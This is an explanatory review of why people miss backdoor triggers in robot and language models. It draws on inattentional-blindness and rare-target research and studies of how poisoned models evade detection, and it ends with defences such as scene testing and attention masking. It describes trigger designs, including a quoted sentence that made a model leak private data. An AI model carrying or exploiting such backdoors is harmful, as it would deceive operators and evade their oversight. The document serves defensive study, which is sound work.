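Forgetting does not easily explain why people fail to report the intruder. In 1983, Becklen and Cervone tested whether people see her but forget her before anyone asks, by stopping the video while the woman was still halfway across. Only 7% reported her, compared with 35% of those who saw the whole video.

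### Noticing what resembles the target

Among viewers who followed the black team, 58% noticed the black gorilla, compared with 27% of those who followed the white team. The umbrella woman wore pale colours unlike either team's, and viewers noticed her about as often whichever team they followed.

A person's attentional set is what they are prepared to notice. In 2005, Most, Scholl and colleagues argued that it affects noticing more than anything else, including how striking the unexpected object is. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes some of the experiments behind this view, in which people tracked either the black or the white shapes moving around a screen. People tracking black shapes noticed an unexpected dark grey object more often than a light grey one, while people tracking white shapes noticed the light grey one more often. About 30%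 of people missed a red cross, although nothing else on the screen was red.

An attentional set can also be based on a category. *Setting sights higher* (Most, 2013) found that the meaning of the things people were tracking affected which unexpected objects they noticed, so the effect isn't limited to colour and shape.

This may make some context-aware triggers easier to notice. An operator following a white bowl might notice a white cup sooner than a red stick or a plaid shirt, because the cup is also white and also crockery. But she could notice the cup and still miss its upside-down position, which triggers the backdoor.

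### A gorilla in the lungs

Experts also miss things in plain view when they are focused on a task. In 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, the small white spots that can indicate cancer. In the last case they inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

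Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe explain in *Normal blindness* (2022) that people identify perhaps 20 items a second and move their eyes about four times a second, so they can identify only about five items between eye movements. The visual system therefore selects what is worth identifying. A radiologist searching for small, white, round things selects those and can miss a large dark shape.

Even a selected item may go unrecognized. In this account, the brain gathers evidence about an item until it can decide what the item is or too much time has passed. It needs less evidence to confirm an item it is looking for than to identify an unexpected one, so it may move on before identifying the unexpected item. An operator might likewise look at a cup without recognizing it.

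Telling people what to look for helps a great deal. Hults and colleagues describe a study of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Radiologists doing a routine reading missed lesions in 21 patients. Two radiologists who knew which kind of lesion to look for found at least one lesion in an average of 55.5 patients.

But Hults and colleagues are wary of attributing every such miss to inattentional blindness. They require that the object be completely unexpected, that people can do their main task without noticing it, and that researchers measure directly whether people noticed it. Many of the medical studies they reviewed fail at least one of these tests. A radiologist expects to find disease of some kind, so a missed lesion may be an ordinary search error, while a missed gorilla is a much clearer case of inattentional blindness.

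Hults and colleagues cite an analysis of 74 samples in which standard tests of attention and memory did little to predict who would notice an unexpected object. Relevant experience may help more. In a simulated traffic stop, 58% of police trainees missed a gun on the car's dashboard, compared with 33% of experienced officers. Experience with robots may not help an operator notice a cup used as a trigger, because it doesn't teach them to worry about cups the way police learn to worry about guns.

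### How blind are people who say they saw nothing?

Researchers usually measure inattentional blindness by asking people whether they noticed anything unusual. Some may say no because they are unsure, or because they don't want to seem to have neglected the task. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* reports experiments on this problem in which 25,000 people each saw at most one unexpected object.

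In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, people judged which arm of a cross was longer while a red line appeared briefly to one side. Afterwards, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. When the researchers told these people that there had been a line and asked which side it was on, 63.6% chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

If a share k of them had seen where the line was and the rest guessed, the expected share of correct answers would be k + (1 − k)/2. Setting this equal to 0.636 gives k ≈ 0.27. In that case, about 21% of all participants were blind to the line's position, rather than 28.6%. Alternatively, most of them may have had a faint impression of the line. Either way, estimates based on the usual question overstate how much people miss.

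Later experiments in the series included trials with no extra object. In one, about 7% of people reported something unusual on these trials, compared with 71% when an extra object appeared. The few false alarms and many misses mean that people were cautious about saying yes. All the displays were simple shapes on a screen, so the results may not carry over to a crowded scene such as a basketball game or a kitchen.

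The wording of questions therefore matters when someone investigates a robot failure. An operator who says she saw nothing unusual might still do better than chance if asked whether the cup was upright or upside down. But her answer would be weak evidence, and a camera recording would be far better.

### From basketballs to a robot arm

An and colleagues argue that context-aware triggers are hard to detect partly because they don't change what the task appears to be. Inattentional blindness could explain this. If the operator still thinks the task is to put the bowl on the plate, she keeps watching the gripper, bowl and plate, and pays little attention to the rest of the counter. A trigger that made the task look different would give her a reason to look elsewhere.

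This is an inference from other tasks, which differ from watching a robot in important ways. The gorilla was in view for five seconds, while a cup may stand on the counter all day. A robot arm can also be slow enough to give the operator time to look around, while people counting passes would lose count if they looked away. But the gorilla moved, and moving things usually attract more attention than still ones.

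The effect also occurs outside the laboratory, without a screen. Hults and colleagues describe joggers who often missed a staged fistfight beside their route while they counted how often the runner ahead touched his head. In another study, many pedestrians missed a clown on a unicycle, especially those talking on a phone.

Even people looking for hazards can miss them. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* describes an experiment by Pammer and colleagues in which people saw photographs of roads for 1.5 seconds each and judged whether it was safe to drive. Ten per cent missed a child running toward the road, and more than half missed an adult or child standing near it. The difference fits the idea that people look for what could affect their task. A cup beside the sink seems even less relevant to moving a bowl than a person standing near the road is to driving.

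But if attention to a task can hide something as conspicuous as a gorilla, it can also hide a yellow sticker or a white block of pixels. Those patches also leave the perceived objective unchanged, so they give an operator no more reason than the cup does to stop watching the bowl. Inattentional blindness may therefore help an attacker who uses an upside-down cup, but it gives the cup no clear advantage over a sticker. The cup still has an advantage only after someone has seen it.

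Warning an operator about triggers may help her notice one kind but not another. In *But Did You See the Gorilla?*, Simons describes a second video he made in 2010 for viewers who already knew about the gorilla. They watched for it and missed other unexpected events. Similarly, an operator who has learned to look for stickers could easily miss a cup used as a trigger.

### Looking for something rare

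If the operator, or a reviewer of recorded scenes, knows that there may be a trigger, the trigger is no longer completely unexpected. They are then searching for it, so missing it would not be inattentional blindness. They may still miss it, because triggers are rare and people are bad at finding rare things.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to find tools among other objects in cluttered images, much as an airport screener looks for weapons. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one image in a hundred contained a tool, they missed 30%. Some of these misses may come from pressing a key too quickly, since people who are allowed to correct their last answer can catch their mistakes.

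The effect is larger for even rarer things. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game about finding illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The game had a list of 78 illegal items, and players seem to have given less attention to the ones that very rarely appeared. Someone searching for an unknown trigger has no list of things to look for.

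Rarity doesn't always make things easier to miss. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports an experiment in which people missed rare lesions no more often than common ones, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. A large red mug on an empty counter might also be easy to find, even if it rarely appeared.

Attempts to improve searches for rare targets have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Jeremy Wolfe and other researchers tried, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped was mixing in short runs of images with many targets and telling people whether their answers were right. It also caused more false alarms, which are a serious problem when almost every scene is harmless.

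### Fifty-one alarms for one trigger

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 kitchen scenes, one of which contains a trigger, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Her d′ is about 2.5, roughly the sensitivity that Biederman and colleagues measured when people knew exactly which object to judge.

On average she will flag 0.8 of the one real trigger and 5% of the other 999 scenes, or about 50. That makes about 51 alarms, and the share that are right is

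0.8 / (0.8 + 49.95) ≈ 1.6%

The table also shows what happens with other assumptions. The 27% comes from the luggage game, and the other rates are invented.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms per 1,000 scenes | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one above | 80% | 5% | 51 | 1.6% |
| One who misses most rare items | 27% | 5% | 50 | 0.5% |
| One who misses most rare items but is also more cautious | 27% | 0.5% | 5 | 5% |
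| Two reviewers like the one above, who must both flag the scene | 64% | 0.25% | 3 | 20% |

The cautious reviewer is probably more realistic than the one above her in the table. Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that rare targets typically reduce false alarms as well as hits. The cautious reviewer wastes less time on false alarms, but she will usually miss the trigger.

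Two reviewers do much better in the calculation because it treats their errors as independent. In practice, a harmless cup that looks odd to one reviewer will often look odd to the other, so they would share many false alarms.

For half of the first reviewer's alarms to be right, her false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08%, or less than one in 1,000 scenes. She could instead check each alarm by running the robot six times and turning the suspicious object over between runs, as in the earlier example with the cup and the loose gripper. Checking 51 alarms this way would take 306 runs, and there would still be a 20% chance that she had missed the trigger.

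If the trigger is a cup that looks the same as harmless cups in many other scenes, she can't do better than chance, and only about one alarm in a thousand will be correct.

### Watching for hours and trusting the machine

Operators also get worse at spotting signals the longer they watch, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in the 1940s while studying why British radar operators missed signals. Participants watched a pointer move around a clock face in regular steps and had to press a key when it occasionally made a double step. They missed noticeably more of the double steps after the first half hour.

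*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments appear only briefly, whereas a medical scan stays in view until the expert moves on. An upside-down cup also stays in view, so a tired operator has many chances to notice it. A gripper closing just short of a bowl is brief, like the signals in those experiments. An operator who looks up afterwards may see that the bowl hasn't moved, but not how the arm missed it.

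People also watch a machine less closely if they trust it. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey called this complacency and concluded that it arises mainly when other tasks compete for people's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't remove it.

In an extreme example from 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator employed to supervise the car was looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the operator's inattention and also criticized Uber for doing too little about complacency.

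This makes a backdoored arm harder to catch, because the operator is least likely to be watching when the arm is otherwise reliable, which is when a failure would be most informative.

### Why one failure rarely reveals its cause

If she does see the arm miss, her first explanation will probably be about the robot. Kim and Hinds found in 2006 that when something went wrong, people blamed a more autonomous robot more, and themselves and others less. An arm that chooses its own movements from a camera image is highly autonomous, so she will more easily think that the robot is bad than that something on the counter made it miss.

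People also tend to see unusual events as causes. When a match starts a fire, people usually name the match as the cause, not the oxygen, although the fire needed both. Hitchcock and Knobe argued in 2009 that people pick out the abnormal factor because it is often the one worth changing. This habit works well for ordinary accidents, but with a backdoor it would lead an operator to suspect a strange sticker rather than a cup that seems normal, even if the cup is the trigger.

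An explanation from the robot might help the operator. In 2021, Das, Banerjee and Chernova gave people without robotics training different explanations of a household robot's failures. They were best at identifying the problem and a solution when the explanation described the circumstances of the failure and what the robot had done before it. But software that added explanations to a VLA might report only that the gripper closed 2 cm short of the bowl, which would be true but would encourage the operator to move the bowl.

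Even someone with no such habits can't learn much from a single failure. Suppose 20 things about the kitchen vary from run to run, each with two equally likely states, such as the cup being upright or upside down, the drawer open or closed, and the light on or off. The failure followed one combination of these states, and any of the 20 could be responsible.

If the upside-down cup is the trigger and the backdoor causes every failure, the cup will be upside down each time. Each of the other 19 things has a 50% chance of being in the same state at the second failure as at the first, so about nine or ten will still be possible causes. After five failures, about one will remain besides the cup (19 / 2⁴ ≈ 1.2). Successful runs would narrow the list faster, because if the arm works with the drawer open and the light on, neither is the trigger.

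Ordinary failures make this method unreliable. If the arm fumbles once while the cup is upright, an operator who expects one cause to explain every failure will rule out the cup.

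## Tests in which people looked for triggers

An and colleagues say that people would find FlowHijack's triggers very hard to detect, but the only source they cite for this is the contextual backdoor attack by Liu and colleagues. That paper describes a test with people, but they were reading code. Other researchers have asked people to find triggers in images, but mostly triggers that are too faint to see easily. An upside-down cup isn't faint, so these tests are only indirect evidence of whether people would notice it.

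### Five programmers and a hidden function

For this code audit, Liu and colleagues gave five Python developers 20 user instructions, each paired with the tampered program that a language model had written for it. Each developer had three to five years of experience. The programs answered questions about pairs of images and called a function named HOI, which contained the attacker's code. HOI is short for "human-object interaction", a common operation in image software.

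The developers had to say whether each program contained anything suspicious or wrong. They flagged none of the 20 when they could not see inside HOI, which is unsurprising because every line they could see was correct. When the researchers showed them all the code, they flagged 65% of the programs, and checking took 15.4 minutes on average. If that is the time per program, checking all 20 takes about five hours. If the 65% means 13 programs out of 20, the 95% confidence interval is about 43% to 82%.

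The audit has no false-alarm rate because all 20 programs contained a backdoor, so a developer who called every program suspicious would have scored 100%. A software scanner for tampered code caught 5%, much less than the developers who could read everything.

Reading the open code is also an unusually direct way to link a trigger to a failure. In Liu and colleagues' driving example, the lines that turn the vehicle towards the dog and speed it up come just below the line that checks for the dog, so a developer who reads them learns what the trigger is and what it does. A VLA's hidden rule is spread across the numbers inside the network, so the owner of the kitchen arm could open the model and find no such lines to read.

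Nobody in the audit looked at a road, a kitchen or the picture of the dog. The paper does say that an attacker can "stealthily" place an object that suits the setting, but this is an assumption about the attack rather than a finding about people. An and colleagues may have had that remark in mind.

### Bent road signs

In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) warp the whole image slightly, as if it were printed on rubber, without adding anything to it. They train the network to respond to that particular warp as the trigger. They argue that people are good at spotting a part that doesn't belong in an image but bad at recognizing small changes of shape.

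Nguyen and Tran took 25 photographs of traffic signs and made an altered copy of each. Forty people looked at the 50 images and said whether each was genuine. Nguyen and Tran repeated the test with four older kinds of trigger and collected 2,000 answers for each. They told participants beforehand how each attack worked and what its images looked like. The d′ values in the table are calculated from two error rates: how often people called altered images genuine, and how often they called genuine images altered.

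| Trigger | Altered images missed | Genuine images flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 2.9 |
| Second picture blended in | 1.4% | 10.1% | 3.5 |
| Wavy stripes | 2.7% | 2.6% | 3.9 |
| Fake reflection | 2.3% | 13.1% | 3.1 |
| Slight bend | 38.6% | 17.4% | 1.2 |

The bend was by far the hardest trigger to find, but people found it more often than not. They judged 72% of the images correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and missed 38.6% of the altered ones. The participants were cautious and called only 39% of all the images altered. Someone who guessed at that rate would have missed 61% of the altered ones. Nguyen and Tran instead say that 38.6% is not far from the 50% that random answers would give, which makes the attack look better than it was. The paper's full title calls the attack "imperceptible", which a d′ of 1.2 doesn't support. Wang, Chen and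 colleagues found a somewhat lower d′, about 0.8, for a slight warp in the same study as the dog harnesses.

False alarms also varied by trigger. People rarely thought that a genuine photograph had the striped trigger, presumably because real photographs almost never have regular stripes across them. They made that mistake more often with reflections, which real photographs do contain, and most often with bends. One of the altered signs that people caught most often had a circle that wasn't quite round, and another had a slightly curved edge, but Nguyen and Tran concede that real signs can look like this too.

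If a trigger resembles ordinary variation, people who look harder for it will also flag more harmless cases. An upside-down cup is an extreme example, because one planted as a trigger can be identical to a harmless one.

In other respects, the bend is a poor model for the cup. An attacker can bend only a digital image, not a real kitchen, and anyone can see which way up a cup is. The test was also easier than a real inspection because half the images were altered, and the set included the unaltered version of each altered sign, so a participant with a good memory could compare the two.

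### Wrong labels and altered pictures

People who review training data see a label beside each image, and the label may reveal more than the image does. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, tested this with 48 experts from three data-labeling companies. The researchers prepared 16 sets of 1,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, each with 100 tampered images and a different attack. A different group of three experts checked each set. They saw each image with its label and decided whether the image was clean and matched the label.

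| What the attacker changed | Attacks tested | Tampered images missed | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 1 | 8.3% | 2.7 |
| Image and label | 10 | 10.8% | 2.6 |
| Image only | 5 | More than 86% | Less than 0.3 |

The experts wrongly flagged an average of 9.13% of the clean images. The d′ values are rough because they are calculated with this same average for every kind of attack.

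People can easily reject a picture of a frog labelled "truck", even if they see nothing wrong with the picture itself. The experts caught about nine in ten of these mismatches and did no better when the image also contained a trigger, so they seem to have been noticing the wrong labels rather than the triggers. The comparison isn't exact, because the label-only figure comes from three people, who together caught 275 of 300 tampered images.

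When the label was correct, the experts did little better than chance. Someone who flagged 100 of the 1,000 images at random would miss about 90 of the tampered ones, and the experts missed more than 86.

Suppose the company deletes every image an expert flags. If the labels were wrong, about 11 tampered images remain among 829, or 1.3% of the set. If only the images were altered, at least 86 remain among about 904, so the tampered share falls only from 10% to about 9.5%. Even the smaller remainder can weaken some automatic defences, which need a sample of clean images for comparison. Zeng and colleagues found that one tampered image in a sample of 100 cut one detector's detection rate for poisoned images from 99.95% to 3.11%.

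In a robot's training data, the label is a movement. An attack that changes only the movement technically belongs to the group that the experts caught most often, but a wrong movement is much harder to notice than a mislabelled image of a frog. A reviewer would probably need software to play the movement back, and even then might miss a gripper that stops 2 cm short of a bowl.

This prediction concerns a kind of data the experts didn't see. Photographs in CIFAR-10 are only 32 pixels wide, and Zeng and colleagues say the effects of resolution and subject matter need further study. Experts might see more of the alterations in a sharper image.

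### One altered picture in five

In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed people groups of five images, exactly one of them altered, and asked them to pick it out. Participants therefore couldn't avoid false alarms by calling nearly everything clean, as they could in a yes-or-no test. Twenty people took part after a briefing on what triggers typically look like. They judged 200 groups from each of three image collections.

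The participants chose the wrong image 80.2% of the time on average, compared with the 80% expected from guessing. The rates for the three collections were 80.78%, 80.43% and 79.45%. These rates are consistent with 4,000 choices per collection, so each person probably judged every group.

With 12,000 choices in all, even a slight ability to see the trigger should have shown up. Suppose people really saw it in a share k of the groups and guessed in the others. The expected share of correct answers is then

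k + (1 − k)/5

Participants were right 19.8% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval reaches about 20.5% if their choices were independent. Assuming they guessed at random whenever they didn't see the trigger, even a rate of 20.5% would mean they saw it in only about 0.6% of groups.

The attack adds its trigger while an image generator produces the picture. Xiang and colleagues point out that generated pictures have other flaws, which make a trigger harder to identify. The network picked up the trigger more easily than people did. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered images that the network assigned to the attacker's class, was 98% on the CIFAR-10 photographs. It averaged 72% over six collections, with a low of 40% on photographs of cars.

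The 80% error rate here can't be compared directly with the 28% for bent signs, because guessing would give an error rate of 80% in this test and 50% in the other. On the d′ scale, the results are about zero for this trigger and 1.2 for the bent signs, which means that people couldn't see this trigger at all but could see the bend with some difficulty.

This is strong evidence that people can fail to notice a trigger even when they know it is there. They miss it because the change is too faint, so the result would be the same whether or not it suited the picture. If one photograph in five showed an upside-down cup and the others an upright cup, a warned participant would pick out the upside-down one almost every time.

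### Odd sentences and ordinary topics

Written triggers make it easier to distinguish whether people can see a trigger from whether they find it suspicious, because anyone who reads a prompt can see all of its text. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) put backdoors into LoRA adapters, small add-on files that adapt a language model to a particular job.

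Two of the adapters had a fixed sentence as their trigger. One such sentence, "SHOW ME ALL OF THE PRIVACY MASK ITEMS", made a model reveal personal details it was supposed to hide. Two other adapters had a topic as their trigger. A chatbot became negative and offensive when the user asked about Joe Biden, and a medical model recommended a particular company's drug when the question involved a basketball player.

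Basketball players get injured, so a question about one is normal for a medical model. The topic therefore resembles a context-aware trigger, while the sentence in capitals is more like a visible patch.

Chen and colleagues tried ONION, a software filter that searches for words that make a text less fluent. It caught 5.3% and 3.4% of the prompts with fixed sentences and none of those with topics. Liu and colleagues had tried the same filter on 20 instructions in which ordinary colour words such as "red" and "yellow" were the triggers, and it identified two.

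The filter is a poor guide to what a person would notice. It passed nearly all the demands in capitals because their grammar is sound, but a human reader would probably wonder why anyone had written them. A topic such as a basketball injury would give a reader much less reason to wonder, because the prompt contains nothing wrong for either the reader or the filter to detect.

The topics had a weakness, as backdoors that used them activated by mistake more often than those that used fixed sentences. Chen and colleagues tested this by replacing each topic with another and by shortening or omitting the fixed sentences. In the finished versions of the attack, the backdoors misfired in 35% and 34% of cases for the topics, compared with 7% and 18% for the sentences. The adapters did different jobs, so the type of trigger may not be the only cause of this difference. A user could notice from these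 misfires that something was wrong without suspecting the topic.

FlowHijack's upside-down cup was more selective, so a trigger can suit its setting without activating the backdoor this often by mistake.

### What the participants had to do

The tests differ in what people knew beforehand and what they had to do to answer correctly. The table also includes the earlier test with dog harnesses, which were the closest to a context-aware trigger because they were visible objects that suited the picture.

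| Test | What people looked at | What they knew | What a correct answer required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Programs, all tampered with | They should look for defects | Suspecting the code and, once it was open, linking trigger and effect |
| Nguyen and Tran | Road signs, half of them altered | How the attack worked | Noticing a faint change |
| Zeng and colleagues | Photographs with labels, a tenth tampered with | They should look for unclean or mislabelled images | Noticing a wrong label or a faint change |
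| Xiang and colleagues | Five images at a time | Exactly one was altered | Noticing a faint change |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues | Dogs in real or generated harnesses | How the attack worked | Telling an edited object from a real one |

The image tests mostly measured whether people noticed alterations, not whether they would have suspected tampering on their own, because the researchers had told participants to look for altered images. A participant who flags a curved edge on a road sign is following those instructions, while a driver who saw the same edge would probably think the sign was bent.

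None of the image tests measured linking either, because the participants never saw a model respond to the trigger and fail. The labelling experts came closest, since they saw the wrong label that the attacker wanted the model to give, but they could reject it without knowing that a trigger existed.

### From a warned participant to an operator

The operator of the kitchen arm gets no briefing about triggers. She wants the arm to put the bowl on the plate, and if she looks at the cup at all, she may be checking whether it is in the way. Triggers are also far rarer in her work than in these tests. People miss a larger share of targets when they are rare, and pay less attention as a shift goes on.

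If warned people who look straight at an image can't see a faint trigger, an unwarned operator almost certainly won't see it. High detection rates carry over much less well to unwarned people. Warned participants found 91% of the patches on road signs, but that rate is a poor guide to how many drivers would notice a patch on the way to work, and an even poorer guide to how many would suspect it. The patch tests probably overestimate how vigilant people are in practice.

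The operator has some advantages over the participants, who saw only still images. She can walk round the counter, pick up the cup, and run the task again. She may know that nobody in her house leaves cups upside down. Above all, she sees the arm miss the bowl, which gives her a reason to look for a cause. A test with images could therefore also underestimate what an operator would eventually work out.

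Putting the upside-down cup into one of the existing tests would not show whether an operator would suspect it. Nearly everyone would find it among upright cups, and if every image showed an upside-down cup, people could only guess.

It would be more useful to show people a video of the arm missing the bowl, without mentioning backdoors, and ask what went wrong. One group would see an upside-down cup on the counter, and another would see a sticker. The questions could become more direct, as they did for viewers of the gorilla video, starting with "What do you think caused this?", then asking whether anything looked out of place, and ending with "Did you see a cup?" The first answers would show whether people linked the object to the failure, and the last would show whether they had noticed it.

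Such a test would need more people than most of the tests above. If 60% of viewers thought the sticker looked out of place and 40% thought the cup did, the researchers would need about 95 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 20 in each group, they would probably miss it.

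## Finding a backdoor when the scene looks normal

An owner who can't tell a cup planted as a trigger from a harmless one can still examine the robot. She can find out where its model came from, run it in many different scenes, look at its internal responses, and check where the arm goes.

### Where the model came from

*FlowHijack* and *BEAT* both assume an attacker who publishes a tampered model as an ordinary download, so the publisher is the first thing to check. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file, lets the owner confirm that her copy matches the developer's release. This detects changes made after the release, but it doesn't help if the developer is the attacker.

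A developer can also release a backdoored model without knowing it. *TabVLA* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who supplies some of the training data but never touches the model. The checksum then matches, because the file is the one the developer meant to release.

Few owners can avoid the problem by doing all the training themselves. Tran and Nguyen (2026), in *Phantasia*, write that adapting a large vision-language model typically takes hundreds to thousands of hours of graphics-processor time, so many organizations rely on models from others. (They are not the Nguyen and Tran who bent the road signs.)

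### What an ordinary trigger costs the attacker

An ordinary object or state can turn up when nobody has planted it. If a trigger occurs by chance in a share p of scenes, the probability that n independent scenes include it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to four invented rates. The last column assumes a robot that does 20 tasks a day, each in a different scene.

| Scenes with the trigger by chance | Chance of meeting it in 300 test scenes | Scenes needed for a 95% chance | Average time between accidental activations |
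|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99.9% | 59 | 1 day |
| 1% | 95% | 299 | 5 days |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 | 50 days |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 | 500 days |

At two minutes per run, testing 300 scenes takes 10 hours and testing 3,000 takes 100 hours. A company that sells robots could do either, but the owner of one kitchen arm probably couldn't.

The scenes also have to be independent, and 300 runs in one kitchen are not. Suppose that 1% of households always keep a cup upside down on the counter and the rest never do. A tester who does 30 runs in each of ten kitchens has sampled only ten scenes, so her chance of seeing the trigger is 9.6%, rather than the 95% she would have with 300 independent scenes. Simulators make it easy to do many runs, but none will include an upside-down cup if the designers never put one in the simulated kitchen.

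A tester doesn't have to wait for a trigger to appear by chance, though. She can turn the cups over, open the drawers and take the lids off. If she lists 100 common objects and states and puts ten in each scene, she can try every item three times in 30 scenes. A context-aware trigger is easier to find than a patch in this respect, because the things that belong in a kitchen make a long but manageable list, while a sticker could show anything.

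### One failure among many

A tester can run scenes that contain the trigger and still not notice the backdoor. Suppose a robot arm fails 5% of its ordinary tasks, and the trigger appears in 3 of 300 test scenes and causes a failure each time. The tester sees about 18 failures instead of 15. That total typically varies by about four in either direction by chance, so she has no reason to suspect anything.

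The small wheeled robots that Liu and colleagues used failed in at least 20% of their runs with no trigger in view. At a 20% failure rate, a tester would expect 60 failures in 300 runs without a backdoor and about 62 with one, but chance alone would typically change the total by about seven.

She can do better by recording what was in each scene. If the arm normally fails 5% of the time, the probability that it would fail in all three scenes with an upside-down cup by chance is 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000. But she would be checking many objects and states at once. If 200 of them each appeared in three scenes, she would expect 0.025 of them to coincide with three ordinary failures. With a robot that fails 20% of the time, she would expect 1.6, so the cup would be one of two or three possible triggers.

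A tester who sees nothing odd about an upside-down cup may not write down its position, so she should keep the video and check it later for details she didn't think to record.

### Changing one object at a time

Repeating the failed runs gives much stronger evidence than counting them. The tester restores each of the 18 failed scenes exactly and runs the task twice more, which takes 36 runs. If ordinary failures happen by chance in 5% of runs, a scene that failed this way will fail both repeats only 1 time in 400. Nearly all the ordinary failures can therefore be ruled out, while the three scenes with the cup fail every time.

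Some harmless scenes also fail every time, perhaps because the bowl is close to the edge of the counter. To tell these scenes from a backdoored one, she has to change the scene. If there are 20 other objects on the counter, she can remove ten and run the task again. If the arm now works, the cause was among the ten she removed; otherwise, it is among those that remain. Halving the possible causes this way leaves one object after at most five rounds, although she should run each round several times to guard against ordinary failures. She has to leave the bowl and plate exactly where they are, since moving them can make even an untampered model fail.

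Suppose this leads her to suspect the cup. It might be the trigger, or it might be in the way. The table gives the results she should expect in each case, and for a bowl that is hard to grip. It ignores random failures.

| Change to the scene | The upside-down cup is a trigger | The cup is in the way | The bowl is hard to grip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Cup removed | Works | Works | Fails |
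| Cup upright in the same place | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Cup upside down, away from the arm | Fails | Works | Fails |
| Original scene, untampered model | Works | Probably fails | Probably fails |

An and colleagues ran part of this test on their own backdoor by moving the cup and turning it over, and their results fit the column for a trigger. They already knew which object to turn over, but a tester would need all the earlier runs to identify it.

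The method finds a trigger only if the tester thinks to vary it. Guo and colleagues used the arm's starting pose as the trigger, so someone who varied only the objects on the counter would miss it. The tester also has to keep the wording of the instruction the same, in case the backdoor needs a trigger word as well. FlowHijack's triggers include a person in a plaid shirt. If the tester wears one during the first session and a plain shirt during the next, the fault will disappear, and she will probably blame a hardware problem such as a loose cable.

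### Training the backdoor away

Instead of looking for the trigger, an owner could train the model further on clean data, which might remove the backdoor. An and colleagues tried this on two sets of simulated tasks, again counting any failed task as a success for the attack. After 10,000 steps of clean training, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to 67.7% on LIBERO-Goal and from 73.3% to 55.6% on LIBERO-Spatial. The last 5,000 steps lowered the rates by only two or three points. The model failed about 4% to 5% of these tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor still caused most of the remaining failures.

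Liu and colleagues tested a similar remedy on their program-writing language model. Users added up to eight clean examples of their own to the tampered ones, which cut the attack's success rate on a set of image questions from 95.2% to 80.6%.

Partly removing a backdoor may make it harder to diagnose. In the earlier six-run test with the cup, a trigger that always works produced a clear pattern about 73% of the time. If the trigger works 67.7% of the time and the arm otherwise fails 10% of the time, as before, that pattern appears in only about 23% of tests (0.677³ × 0.9³). The owner would see fewer failures but have more trouble explaining them.

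### Looking inside the model

Software can run a version of the one-object test on the image, so nobody has to move a real object. *TrustVLA* describes a defence that monitors a VLA's uncertainty at each layer. When the pattern across layers looks abnormal, the software covers a small part of the image. If the pattern then returns to normal, that part was probably responsible.

The defence reduced the success rates of two attacks, *BadVLA* and INFUSE, in tests while preserving performance on ordinary tasks. INFUSE is an attack that persists after further training on clean data. In *When Attention Betrays*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) present a related defence called Bera. It looks for parts of the image that receive an unusual amount of the model's attention, masks the area around them, and fills in the gap to produce a picture without the trigger. They report that this restored normal behaviour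 on several kinds of robot.

Both defences work only if the trigger fits within an area they can cover. A cup, like a sticker, is compact enough in principle, but an unusual starting pose isn't, because it changes the whole arm. If the software also showed the operator which area it had covered, she could link the object directly to the failure, which she is unlikely to do by watching.

Xu and colleagues propose to reconstruct the trigger without waiting for it to appear. Their own attack makes a robot drop whatever it is holding when a red dot appears in the camera image. To find such a dot, the software compares the suspect model with a clean one and searches for a change to the picture that makes their movements differ as much as possible. It measures the difference as

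D = (1/d) Σ (bⱼ − cⱼ)²

b and c are the movements from the suspect and clean models, and d is the number of values in each movement, usually seven. If the movements differ only in the gripper value, −1 (open) in one and +1 (closed) in the other, D is 4/7, or about 0.57. The search also penalizes changes that are strong, scattered or cover a lot of the picture, so it favours a small, compact mark over something like an upside-down cup.

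The abstract of *TabVLA* presents a method of reconstructing triggers as a potential defence, but preliminary trials produced no stable and accurate reconstructions. Xu and colleagues don't know whether their software or the approach itself caused the failure. The method also needs a clean model for comparison, and an owner who had one that was good at the same tasks could use that model instead.

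The red dot is a fixed trigger that depends heavily on its position. When the attack used only the dot, moving it from the corner of the image to the centre cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 99.5% to 0.5%. An attack counted as successful if the gripper opened within a twentieth of a second. Untampered models did the same in 3% to 4% of trials, so even this narrow definition counts some ordinary behaviour as an attack.

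### People with a better tool

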